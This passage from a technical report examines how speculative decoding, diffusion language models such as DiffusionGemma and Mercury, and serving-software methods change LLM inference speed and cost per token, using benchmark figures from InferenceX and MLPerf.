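Even with DFlash, the main model waits while the drafter works. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (Hersche, Mc Auliffe et al., 2026) removes most of that wait by drafting during verification. Its system, PaPaSpec, starts the next draft before the main model has finished checking the current one, so it prepares several continuations. If the current draft is "The cat loves", it may prepare one continuation in case the main model corrects this to "The cat eats" and another in case the correction is "The dog". If one of these matches the main model's output, the next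 draft is ready. Otherwise, the main model has to wait while the system drafts again. PaPaSpec needs a specially trained drafter, which had its own chip in the main experiments.

### Gains on a busy server

Early papers mostly measured a single request at a time, where speculation works best. Liu and colleagues also tested it with large batches, using vLLM, a widely used serving engine, on H100 chips. On school mathematics problems, EAGLE made an 8-billion-weight Llama model 1.73 times as fast at batch size 1, but only 1.21 times at batch size 128.

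Some systems draft a tree of alternatives instead of one sequence, so that a wrong guess on one branch doesn't end the round. In a separate test on school mathematics with Qwen3-8B, a tree of 21 tokens raised tokens per pass from 2.25 to 2.92 and gave the best speed for single requests, but the main model rejected more than nine in ten of the tokens it checked. By batch size 64, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every workload, while a plain three-token draft still beat it.

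Abramovich and colleagues at NVIDIA compared drafters at batch size 32 on 880 prompts chosen for variety. Each drafter proposed three tokens per round, and the software always took the most likely token. The figures below are output speeds relative to ordinary decoding.

| Main model | N-gram lookup | Separate drafter | EAGLE-3 | Built-in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88× | 1.60× | 1.90× | – |
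| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.29× | – | 1.34× | – |
| Qwen3 235B | – | 1.17× | 1.33× | – |
| Qwen3-Next | – | – | 1.06× | 1.20× |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | – | – | 1.45× |

Measurements of Llama 3.3 70B with EAGLE-3 show cost per token falling while FLOP per token rises. The model produced an average of 2.44 tokens per pass, equivalent to an α of about 0.68 in the formula. Each pass covered four positions, so the main model used about 1.64 times the usual FLOP per token, before counting the drafter. If the chip costs the same per hour, the cost per token fell by 47 per cent.

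Speculative decoding works better on predictable text. In the same tests, DeepSeek R1 averaged 2.76 tokens per pass on code and 2.14 on role-play. Long reasoning also seems to suit speculation, because the model keeps repeating its own symbols and phrases. On two sets of hard science and mathematics questions, Liu and colleagues measured gains of 1.64 to 1.80 times with EAGLE-3 for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, and 1.50 to 1.58 times with simple n-gram lookup. They tested only medium batch sizes because long answers fill the chip's memory with cached text.

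Results for agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools, are less encouraging. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a programming agent on Qwen3-8B in vLLM. EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding when the server handled one request at a time, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. With the maximum set to 256, EAGLE-3 ran at between 0.45 and 1.05 times ordinary speed across four agent workloads and three models.

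Wang and colleagues blame wasted checking, since the main model rejected 53 per cent of EAGLE-3's drafted tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even with an α of 0.8, the software discards 41 per cent of a four-token draft on average, because it drops everything after the first rejection. In Liu and colleagues' comparison with trees, the main model rejected more than half of the three-token drafts for Qwen3-8B, but speculation helped even at batch size 64. Differences in draft length, text length and engine settings may account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues' own method needs no trained drafter and looks up drafts only in earlier text from the same kind of step, such as reasoning or a tool call. It cut rejections to 26 per cent and beat ordinary decoding on every agent workload, by up to 2.02 times.

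A formula from Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, shows why a gain can turn into a loss as traffic grows. In a real server the batch size isn't a fixed setting, because it depends on how fast requests arrive and how long each one takes. They therefore express the gain in terms of load:

speedup = (1 / F) × (1 + (1 − V) × r / (1 − r))

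F is the ratio of fixed processing time, such as the time spent reading weights, with speculation to that without it. V is the same ratio for processing time that grows with traffic, and r is the load as a share of the level at which the ordinary server would saturate. In their tests, F was always below 1, so speculation always helped on a lightly loaded server. V was usually above 1 unless the acceptance rate was very high. If F = 0.5 and V = 1.2, for example, the gain is twofold on an almost empty server and 1.6-fold at r = 0.5, and it disappears at about r = 0.71.

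They also found that the best draft length was much longer for a quiet server than for a busy one, so settings copied from single-request papers work poorly under heavy traffic. An operator can avoid the loss by shortening the drafts at busy times or switching speculation off, but on a full server this means giving up most of the saving.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. At small batch sizes, each extra drafted token may need experts that the chip wouldn't otherwise have read from memory, which makes checking drafts less efficient, as Patel and colleagues point out. At larger batch sizes, the chip is already reading most of the experts, but each expert still has few tokens to process. Abramovich and colleagues therefore expect speculation to keep helping these models at batch sizes where other models have no spare computing capacity.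 Many of the largest open-weight models are of this type, so tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama may understate what operators of those larger models can gain.

### Why the largest figures are so large

Across models and settings, PaPaSpec generated text 3.44 to 5.98 times as fast as ordinary decoding, averaged over seven benchmarks. It handled one request at a time, with the main model and drafter each on its own H100. If both chips cost the same, the second doubles the hourly cost, so the cost per token falls by a factor of 1.7 to 3.0. PaPaSpec was 19 to 31 per cent faster than DFlash, which drafts and checks in turn and so doesn't need the second chip. DFlash would therefore produce cheaper tokens, unless several main models could share one drafting chip. With up to 16 requests at once, PaPaSpec was 1.7 to 11.1 per cent faster than D-PACE, an improved version of DFlash.

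In one configuration of the InferenceX benchmark, Patel and colleagues found that turning on multi-token prediction cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, counting both input and output, a 4.4-fold reduction with the same model and chips. This is far more than the 1.45-fold gain that Abramovich and colleagues measured for this model at batch size 32, and more than their average of 2.55 tokens per pass could explain by itself.

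Another InferenceX comparison suggests where the rest of the saving comes from. It holds the output speed for each user at 150 tokens a second and lets the batch size vary. Without speculation, the system has to complete 150 passes a second, so each pass must take less than 7 milliseconds and can serve only a few requests. With 2.55 tokens per pass, it needs only about 59 passes a second, so each round can last 17 milliseconds and serve many more users. On NVIDIA's GB300 system, the cost fell from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, or about 21-fold.

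Most of that 21-fold fall therefore comes from larger batches, which speculation makes possible at a speed the customer will accept. The saving applies to customers who need fast output, such as programmers waiting for a coding assistant. Customers who will accept slow output can already share large batches, so multi-token prediction saves much less for them. Applying the 21-fold figure to all of a provider's traffic would greatly overstate how much cheaper the model had become.

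InferenceX also tests the models on random text, which may be unusually easy or hard to continue. Patel and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the main model accepted drafts at similar rates on random text and on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat prompts. Abramovich and colleagues consider MT-Bench too small and uniform to settle the matter. In their test of GPT-OSS 120B with EAGLE-3, random inputs overstated throughput under speculation by 23 per cent on average. If the same error applied to the $0.057 figure, the true cost would be about $0.07, still 3.6 times cheaper than without multi-token prediction.

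Better drafting could increase these gains. Liu and colleagues simulated a system with perfect foresight, which always picked the better of EAGLE and n-gram lookup for the next position and drafted only as many tokens as the main model would accept. At best, it ran 4.9 times as fast as ordinary decoding, on a model with 8 billion weights. Such a system would also remove most of the extra FLOP, nearly all of which come from rejected drafts.

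## Can a model write many tokens at once?

In parallel decoding, the model fills several positions in one pass, without the separate source of guesses that speculative decoding needs. Some versions need no training and produce the same text as ordinary decoding, but they save little time. Diffusion language models are much faster, but they have to be trained to write this way, and the fastest ones often give worse answers.

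### Guessing a whole block

Jacobi decoding, named after a method for solving equations, starts with arbitrary tokens in every position of a block. In each pass, the model predicts the most likely token for every position from the prompt and the tokens currently in the earlier positions. The software replaces the whole block with these predictions and repeats. It stops when a pass changes nothing (*CLLMs*, 2024).

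Suppose the prompt is "Roses are red," and ordinary decoding would continue with "violets are blue" and a full stop. An invented run might go like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | the | the | the | the |
| After pass 1 | violets | sky | sky | sky |
| After pass 2 | violets | are | blue | blue |
| After pass 3 | violets | are | blue | . |
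| After pass 4 | violets | are | blue | . |

The first position depends only on the prompt, so it is correct after one pass. Each later position needs at most one more pass than the one before it, so a block of four tokens never takes more than four passes. In this example, "blue" appears early because the model happens to predict it after "violets sky" too. The text is complete after three passes, but the software needs a fourth to confirm that nothing changes. Ordinary decoding would also have taken four passes.

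Fu, Bailis and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Sequential Dependency of LLM Inference Using Lookahead Decoding*, found that Jacobi decoding hardly reduces the number of passes in real models either. The model often produces a correct token in the wrong position, and later passes often overwrite tokens that were already correct. *Make Some Noise* (2024) attributes the poor results to a lack of "denoising" ability, which means recovering good text from corrupted text. In ordinary training the earlier tokens are always real text, never wrong guesses like "violets sky sky". Training a model on the intermediate blocks from Jacobi runs helps a great deal, but it changes the weights.

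Lookahead decoding, Fu and colleagues' method, makes some use of the failed attempts without any training. The software saves short sequences of tokens that appear as the block changes. When the answer reaches a token that begins one of these sequences, the model checks the rest as it would check a draft. Each pass both generates new guesses and checks old ones, and the checking preserves the model's output distribution.

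Lookahead decoding ran 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as ordinary decoding for single requests on A100 chips, and did best on code. On MT-Bench, it made a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights 1.78 times as fast, compared with 1.44 times for n-gram lookup. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), from a different group, reports only 1.2 to 1.6 tokens per pass with lookahead decoding.

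The method uses much more arithmetic than ordinary decoding. With the 7-billion-weight model, each pass covered about 120 positions and produced 1.96 tokens, so each token took around 60 times the usual FLOP, compared with 1.55 times in the earlier example of speculative decoding. By Erdil's formula, an H100 has spare capacity for about 300 positions per pass, so three such requests at once would exceed it. Fu and colleagues also spread the work over eight chips, which made code completion up to four times as fast. If every chip costs the same, each token costs about twice as much as on one chip.

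### Starting from noise

Diffusion language models learn to predict many tokens at once, a skill that ordinary models lack. In training, the developer replaces a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them. Some models use a blank "mask" as the replacement, and others use random tokens from the vocabulary. To write, the software starts with a block of masks or random tokens. In each step, the model predicts every position at once, and the software keeps the most certain predictions and leaves the rest for later steps.

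Google's DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from June 2026, generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. It fills each block with random tokens and refines them for up to 48 steps, but stops early once its predictions are confident and the most likely tokens stay the same for two steps in a row. This takes about 12 steps on average. One more pass stores the finished block, which the model then freezes before starting the next one. The model therefore produces roughly 20 tokens per pass.

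Within a block, every position can influence every other, including those before it, and the model can revise tokens it has already accepted. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the answer to a sum before the working. The ordinary Gemma 4 model first answered −1, worked through the sum and then had to correct itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1 but changed it to −25 while still refining the block. Many masked models can't revise an answer this way because their tokens stay fixed once accepted.

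### "New City"

A pass gives a separate set of probabilities for each position, so when the software fills two positions in the same step, it has to choose each token independently of the other. With DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, even two positions have about 69 billion possible combinations, and the pass doesn't give a probability for each one.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with city names. Suppose the right answer is "New York" half the time and "Mexico City" half the time. The first word is equally likely to be "New" or "Mexico", and the second "York" or "City". A model that chooses both words independently produces all four combinations equally often, so half its answers are "New City" or "Mexico York". Ordinary decoding avoids this because it chooses the first word before calculating which word should follow it.

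A perfect model would make the same mistake. If the model writes the whole text in one step, its error, measured as the divergence between its distribution and the true one, can't fall below

C = (sum of the uncertainty at each position) − (uncertainty of the whole text)

Uncertainty here means entropy in bits, calculated for a given prompt. In the city example, each position has one bit of uncertainty, for a total of two, but the pair together has only one, so C is the difference, one bit. Kang and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error never rises as the model takes more steps, and that it reaches zero when the model writes one token per step.

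C is zero for copying a list, since the prompt fixes every item. For shuffling a list, C grows without limit as the list gets longer, because an item placed in one position can't appear in any other. An otherwise perfect model always succeeds at shuffling four names if it writes them one at a time. By Kang and colleagues' formula, its success rate falls to 37.5 per cent if it writes two names per step, and to 9.4 per cent if it writes all four at once.

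ParallelBench tests the same effect on 17 tasks, such as rearranging a queue of customers or making a sentence from given words. LLaDA 1.5, an open-weight masked diffusion model, copied queues almost perfectly no matter how many tokens it wrote per step, but its accuracy at shuffling them fell from nearly perfect to zero as that number rose. Its grammar also got worse, most sharply when it had to build a sentence from unrelated words. The 2025 version of Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, could reverse queues of up to 20 names almost perfectly but failed to shuffle the longer ones, although any new order counts as a shuffle. For ordinary models, shuffling was easier than reversing.

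Extra training on the queue tasks raised one-at-a-time accuracy to nearly 100 per cent but didn't fix the shuffling problem. Asking LLaDA to reason first helped, but it took eight times as many output tokens. The software can also be set to accept only tokens above a confidence threshold, but a model that shuffles correctly then goes back to writing one token at a time.

DiffusionGemma uses a related safeguard. In each step it accepts tokens in order from least to most uncertain, and stops accepting them when their combined uncertainty reaches a set limit, since a token that is nearly certain can't depend much on its neighbours. Its developers acknowledge that inconsistencies can still occur and that the model occasionally gets stuck repeating a word. Diffusion drafters such as DFlash avoid the loss of quality because the main model checks their drafts, so a bad combination of tokens only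 slows generation.

### What DiffusionGemma gains and loses

The size of DiffusionGemma's speedup depends on what it is compared with. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced output "up to 4x faster", and Google DeepMind's product page gives four to five times. In the technical report's measurements for one request on one H100, DiffusionGemma produced 1,456 tokens a second. That is 7.1 times as fast as the Gemma 4 model it came from with ordinary decoding (204 tokens a second), and 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding through multi-token prediction (303 tokens a second).

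Each DiffusionGemma pass processes 256 positions to produce about 20 tokens, so each token takes roughly 13 times as many FLOP as in an ordinary model. The pass takes about 2.8 times as long as an ordinary one, because it handles more positions and has to read many more of the model's experts from memory. The method works only while arithmetic capacity is idle. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction begins to produce more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma, although Google hadn't yet tuned DiffusionGemma for large batches. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warn that DiffusionGemma can cost more to run than an ordinary model on a busy cloud server.

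Users also have to wait for the first block. *Google Releases DiffusionGemma* reports tests by the vLLM developers in which the average time to the first token rose from 53 to 489 milliseconds. The average request still finished sooner, in 0.88 seconds instead of 2.87, partly because DiffusionGemma's answers were shorter.

The loss of quality varies a lot between tests. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also gives scores for DiffusionGemma when it generates one token at a time, which it can still do with the same weights. All the scores below are with reasoning switched on.

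| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |

On AIME, the new weights account for about 4 of the 19 points lost and parallel writing for the other 15, but in programming most of the loss comes from the weights. Some of the loss from parallel writing occurs because DiffusionGemma reasons more briefly in that mode, rather than because of the independence problem.

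A fairer test of the speedup compares DiffusionGemma with a faster setting of Gemma 4 that has a similar loss of quality. On the seven tests that the report uses for its speed figures, Gemma 4 averages 89.3 with reasoning and takes about 24 seconds to write an answer. With reasoning switched off, it averages 83.9 and takes about 6 seconds. DiffusionGemma averages 80.8 with reasoning and takes about 2.7 seconds. It is therefore only 2.2 times as fast as Gemma 4 without reasoning, which scores slightly higher and needs no new weights.

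### Mercury's speed, from inside and outside

Inception, an American start-up, sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, published by The Decoder, gives the company's figure for Mercury 2 at its February 2026 launch as 1,009 tokens a second on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Outside tests differ on whether customers get that speed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a median of about 987 tokens a second, with a lot of variation, according to the DiffusionGemma report. Google's researchers timed requests through a public service in July and estimated 489 to 600, depending on the tests and the reasoning setting. Google is a competitor, but its researchers allowed for network delays and suggest that different hardware or prompts could explain the gap.

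Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. The company's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model writes 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times the speed of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and scores better on a range of benchmarks. Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the benchmark results are the company's own. Inception also says that Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1 and just as fast. It doesn't say how many chips it used, so we can infer little about the cost of a token from the speed.

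Mercury shows that a diffusion model can be good at mathematics. In Google's tests, Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on AIME at its high reasoning setting, above Gemma 4's 88.3, but it scored lower than Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond. There is no version of Mercury that writes one token at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much writing in parallel lowers its quality.

### How much "without new training" covers

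An operator can apply lookahead decoding to a finished model without new training and get the same output, but the speedup is modest and depends on idle chips. Diffusion gives much larger speedups but requires training new weights.

Google's documents support the claim that converting Gemma 4 took less than 10 per cent of its original training, measured in tokens, but the technical report gives no figure in FLOP. The share of FLOP could well be higher, because the model processes training text both as clean context and as noisy blocks, and in the second stage of training it also generates text to learn from. Even at three times the FLOP per token, the conversion would take less than 30 per cent of the original FLOP, which is below the one-third share at which the European Commission would normally treat another company doing the conversion as the provider.

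*Google Releases DiffusionGemma* describes an earlier project that needed an even smaller share. It converted a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights using about 65 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the 2 trillion that Meta used to train it. For the largest models, even a small share is a lot of computation. Ten per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run is 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold.

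A converted model also needs new safety tests, because it no longer gives the same answers as the original. Its operator can change those answers again without further training. For example, DiffusionGemma scores 69.1 on AIME when it writes in parallel and 84.2 when it writes one token at a time, with the same weights and training compute.

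## How much do serving systems add on the same chips?

Since autumn 2025, better serving software has doubled or nearly tripled the output of some new chips on the same model within six months. On older chips that engineers had already tuned, it has sometimes added nothing. Research papers report much larger gains from individual methods, but they compared those methods with systems that wasted far more capacity than current ones do. None of these methods requires a new training run.

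### Where the waste was

Early serving software formed a batch of requests and ran it until the longest answer was complete. Suppose four requests need 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens. The batch runs for 500 steps and produces 800 tokens, although its four places could have produced 2,000. Orca, a system that researchers in Seoul published in 2022, reduces this unused capacity with continuous batching, which removes finished answers after every step and puts waiting requests in their place.

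Memory also limited the size of batches. Earlier software reserved enough cache space for the longest answer each request might produce. Only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory in existing systems held data for actual tokens, according to the 2023 vLLM paper. vLLM divides the memory into small blocks, much as an operating system does, and gives a request another block only when it needs one, so the chip can hold more requests at once.

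FlashAttention (2022) cuts traffic between the processor and its main memory. A model uses earlier text by scoring each token against the ones before it. Ordinary software wrote the whole table of scores to main memory and read it back. FlashAttention computes the table in tiles small enough to stay on the processor, and gets the same result apart from rounding. It speeds up both training and inference, but its developers' best-known measurements are of training.

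Prefix caching avoids processing the same text twice. Many requests begin with the same instructions or with the history of a conversation, so the software keeps the cache for that text and skips its prefill the next time. Agents benefit most because they send a growing history back to the model at every step. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the sessions behind MLPerf Endpoints, a new industry benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

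SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe recorded sessions with coding agents in which the median input was 140,000 tokens. In theory, a perfect prefix cache could supply a median of 99.2 per cent of the input, so for a typical request the chip would prefill about 1,100 tokens instead of 140,000. Prefix caching therefore reduces the amount of arithmetic, unlike speculative decoding, which increases it.

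But the caches take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek R1 needs about 500 megabytes for 8,192 tokens, according to Patel and colleagues, so a text of 140,000 tokens would take about 8.5 gigabytes. When the chip's memory is full, the software moves caches to the server's main memory and then to disk, which are both slower.

Lower-precision numbers take up less memory and less time to read. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on one H100, about seven caches fit alongside the weights at one byte per weight, and 34 fit at half a byte. The chip reads nearly 80 gigabytes per step in both cases, so each user gets tokens at the same speed, but total output rises almost fivefold. GPTQ, a 2022 method, compresses a trained model to three or four bits per weight without retraining.

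Newer chips can also calculate directly with four-bit numbers. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* describes how SGLang, a widely used serving engine, does this on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB200. Four-bit experts halve the token traffic between chips, and eight-bit caches halve the memory traffic of attention.

Running a model with fewer bits per number can change its answers. In Patel and colleagues' accuracy checks, DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher with eight-bit numbers than with four-bit ones on school mathematics, a test they consider too easy to reveal much. A small average loss on easy questions doesn't rule out a larger loss on other tasks. An operator who switches to four bits after a safety test is serving a slightly different model from the one tested.

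Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share chips, because each new prompt interrupts the answers that other users are waiting for. DistServe, a system from 2024, puts the two phases on separate chips, so operators can match the number of chips in each group to the work. For long prompts and short answers, Patel and colleagues' cheapest, slowest settings used up to four prefill groups for each decode group, while the fastest used three or four decode groups for each prefill group. With separate chips, each request's cache has to cross the network before decode can start.

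The last of these methods spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. Each layer of DeepSeek R1 has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, of which each token uses eight. On one server with eight chips, each chip holds 32 of the 256 experts per layer. On 64 chips, each holds only four, which leaves more memory for caches. Each expert then receives tokens from all 64 chips instead of eight, so a chip processes eight times as many tokens each time it reads an expert's weights.

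This traffic between chips needs fast links, so the gain comes partly from hardware. The B200 and the GB200 use the same processor design, but a GB200 rack joins 72 chips with fast links, while a B200 server joins eight. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a GB200 chip produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were so small.

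Another problem is that some experts get more tokens than others. Lambda, a cloud company, tested a method called BLAZE that steers a token away from a busy expert when another expert scores almost as well. Throughput rose by 3.9 per cent, and the wait for the first token fell by 31 per cent for the slowest 1 per cent of requests. The method needs no retraining and stayed within the benchmark's accuracy limit, but the answer to a prompt can depend on how busy the server is.

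The gains below are the ones the developers announced, each against the systems of its day.

| Method | System | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching | Orca, 2022 | 36.9 times the throughput at the same latency | NVIDIA's FasterTransformer, running GPT-3 175B |
| Paged cache memory | vLLM, 2023 | 2 to 4 times the throughput at the same latency | FasterTransformer and Orca |
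| Tiled attention | FlashAttention, 2022 | Up to 3 times the training speed | A standard implementation of GPT-2 |
| Prefix caching, with other changes | SGLang, 2024 | Up to 6.4 times the throughput | Other serving systems, on tasks with much repeated text |
| Fewer bits per weight | GPTQ, 2022 | About 3.25 times the speed for one request | The same model with 16-bit weights on A100 chips |
| Separate prefill and decode | DistServe, 2024 | Up to 7.4 times as many requests within set time limits | Systems that run both phases on the same chips |
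| Experts spread over many chips, with separate prefill | SGLang on 96 H100s, 2025 | Up to 5 times the output | Splitting every layer across the same chips |

### Speed for one user against output for all

Faster answers require smaller batches, which can greatly reduce total output. In one InferenceX configuration, SemiAnalysis raised the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, and output per chip fell about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

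Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, running at about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues compare it with DeepSeek R1 on B200 chips, where a million output tokens cost about $0.56 when each user received 50 tokens a second and around $4 at 125. That is also 2.5 times the speed, for about seven times the cost. They acknowledge that the two models differ, and Anthropic's price needn't follow its costs. Still, the DeepSeek figures show that the cost of a token can change sevenfold with no change in the system's efficiency, so a fair comparison over time has to hold speed constant.

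Faster output can save money overall for a customer whose other equipment sits idle while the model generates output. In Patel and colleagues' example, a coding agent runs its work on a $3.3 million rack of chips. If the agent were 2.5 times slower, its owner would need 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work in the same time, which would cost about $5 million more.

Software can also extend the fast end of the range. Ordinary engines run a model as thousands of small programs in sequence, with a brief pause between them. The pauses hardly matter with large batches but add up when a single user wants hundreds of tokens a second. TileRT, an engine that some Chinese companies now use for premium services, compiles all of decode into one program that stays on the chip.

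On eight B200s, TileRT generated 340 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights. The previous best in SemiAnalysis' data was 181, on a newer and more expensive GB300 system. But TileRT handled only one request at a time in this test and produced about 160 tokens a second per chip. The GB300 system produced about 240 per chip while serving 12 requests at 154 tokens a second each. TileRT therefore answers one user much faster but doesn't necessarily make tokens cheaper.

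### The same model on the same chips

Measuring the effect of software alone requires repeating a test on the same chip with the same model, which InferenceX does regularly. With DeepSeek R1 and the SGLang engine, output per B200 chip doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. On the H200, from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, output with NVIDIA's own engine didn't change in four months. Patel and colleagues explain that the Hopper software had been excellent from the start and was already close to the theoretical peak for this workload.

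The doubling applies to the points on the curve that improved most, and Patel and colleagues give no average. The H200 result covers only one model on a single server, so it leaves out any gain from spreading the experts over more servers. Performance improved steadily on both Hopper and Blackwell chips between two versions of the software in tests of a different model and engine, GPT-OSS 120B on vLLM.

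Chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, also show how much software gains depend on the starting point. Software improvements nearly doubled the output of AMD's MI355X on DeepSeek R1 in less than two months, but much of the chip's software was still immature at the start. Gains can also be lost. On the older MI325X, some improvements in AMD's own version of vLLM seem not to have reached the official version, so users then had to run it without them.

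A second record comes from MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit results under common rules. For DeepSeek R1, a system must keep at least 99 per cent of the 16-bit model's accuracy, so companies can't improve their results by giving up much accuracy. NVIDIA compared results for its GB300 chips in version 6.0, published in April 2026, with those in version 5.1, published six months earlier.

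| Model and test | Version 5.1, tokens a second per chip | Version 6.0, tokens a second per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

NVIDIA took the underlying results from MLCommons' published tables and calculated the per-chip figures itself. Output per chip is not a primary MLPerf metric.

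Much of the largest gain came from narrowing the gap between DeepSeek's server and offline results. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within time limits, while in the offline test it can process all the requests in the most efficient batches. Server output was half of offline output in version 5.1 and 82 per cent in version 6.0. If that share had stayed at half, the server gain would have been 1.68-fold, the same as the offline gain. The other factor of 1.65 came from meeting the time limits while wasting less of the chip's capacity. Little of that kind of gain is left, because a server that matched today's offline result would be only 1.22 times as fast as it is now.

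Version 5.1 was also the GB300's first appearance in the benchmark, so NVIDIA was measuring progress from an early, unpolished state. But according to NVIDIA, the systems in that round already used four-bit weights and spread the experts over many chips, so the 2.77-fold gain came on top of those methods. NVIDIA credits the gain to speeding up and merging the programs that run on the chip, and to balancing prompts better between chips.

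The gain also depends on the operator. The cloud company Nebius achieved the 2.77-fold result, while its competitor CoreWeave reports about twice the version 5.1 level for the same model, test and type of chip. Gains were smaller for small, ordinary models. Lambda measured a gain of up to 9 per cent from newer software when running Llama 3.1 8B on B200 chips. The baseline was the best earlier result on the same hardware, which another company had submitted.

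The next round, version 6.1, came in September 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes gains of up to 1.6 times over version 6.0 to software but doesn't name the test. Throughput on DeepSeek R1 seems to have risen much less, at least offline. In NVIDIA's tables for the two rounds, the output of 288 GB300 chips rose from 2.49 million tokens a second to 2.71 million, a gain of 8 per cent. The best results for eight B200s in each round came from different operators and differ by less than 1 per cent.

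Even the 8 per cent gain most likely came from NVIDIA getting better at running four racks together, rather than from faster chips. The four-rack system reached about 9,390 tokens a second per chip, less than the 9,821 that a smaller GB300 system had already reached in version 6.0. For this model and test, software therefore produced a large gain in the chip's first six months and little or none in the next five.

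Larger figures for software gains usually need a caveat. NVIDIA announced in October 2025 that software had cut the cost per token of GPT-OSS 120B on the B200 fivefold in two months. That figure comes from the vendor, and OpenAI had released the model only two months earlier, so engineers had barely begun to tune for it.

Other headline gains combine the effects of software and new chips. LMSYS's fourfold gain for DeepSeek R1 compares Blackwell chips with older Hopper ones. In the first edition of MLPerf Endpoints, in November 2026, NVIDIA reported more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt for Vera Rubin as for its predecessor, the GB300, but MLCommons had yet to verify the Vera Rubin results. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that chipmakers choose different systems, models and tests to highlight their strengths, so even results from the same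 round are only partly comparable.

### Why the gains don't simply multiply

The published gains can't simply be multiplied together. Multiplying Orca's 36.9, the low end of vLLM's range and DistServe's 7.4 gives about 550. But none of the three reduces the arithmetic per token, and by Erdil's formula, an H100 running Llama 3 70B can't produce more than about 300 times its output at batch size 1, however well the software fills its batches. The systems that Orca and the others improved on already used batches, so they had even less to gain.

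One reason is that the baselines differ. In its developers' tests, vLLM handled up to 22 times as many requests as FasterTransformer, but only 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as a version of Orca that knew the length of each answer in advance. An operator who already runs vLLM has continuous batching and paged memory and can't gain from them again. The figures also measure different things. GPTQ's is the speed of a single request, Orca's is total output, and DistServe's is the number of requests that meet a time limit.

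Many methods also draw on the same idle capacity. Cutting the weights of Llama 3 70B from eight bits each to four doubles an H100's speed at batch size 1, because the chip has half as much to read. At batch size 300, the change adds nothing to total output, because arithmetic is the limit and the H100 can't calculate any faster with four-bit numbers. The chip reaches the same maximum output at batch size 150, so each user's answer arrives twice as fast. Speculative decoding, including multi-token prediction, also uses up this spare arithmetic capacity.

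Gains from different methods can multiply when a chip is running far below the limit. In the earlier example, the H100 held seven texts with one-byte weights and 34 with half-byte weights. If its software wasted two-thirds of the cache memory, it would hold only about two texts with one-byte weights and 11 with half-byte weights. Paged memory would recover the wasted space and roughly triple the number in either case. Combining it with half-byte weights would raise the number from two to 34, and the chip would still be using only about a tenth of its arithmetic capacity. The gain from the same method can therefore range from large to none, depending on the operator.

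Combining methods also takes engineering work. On AMD's MI355X, four-bit numbers worked reasonably well on a single server, and separating prefill and decode worked well with eight-bit numbers. When Patel and colleagues combined four-bit numbers with separate prefill and decode, the system did worse than a single server at higher speeds, although they had predicted from their modelling that it would do better. They blame immature software, which AMD can fix. Some of the gains AMD reports in future will therefore come from combining methods that already worked individually.

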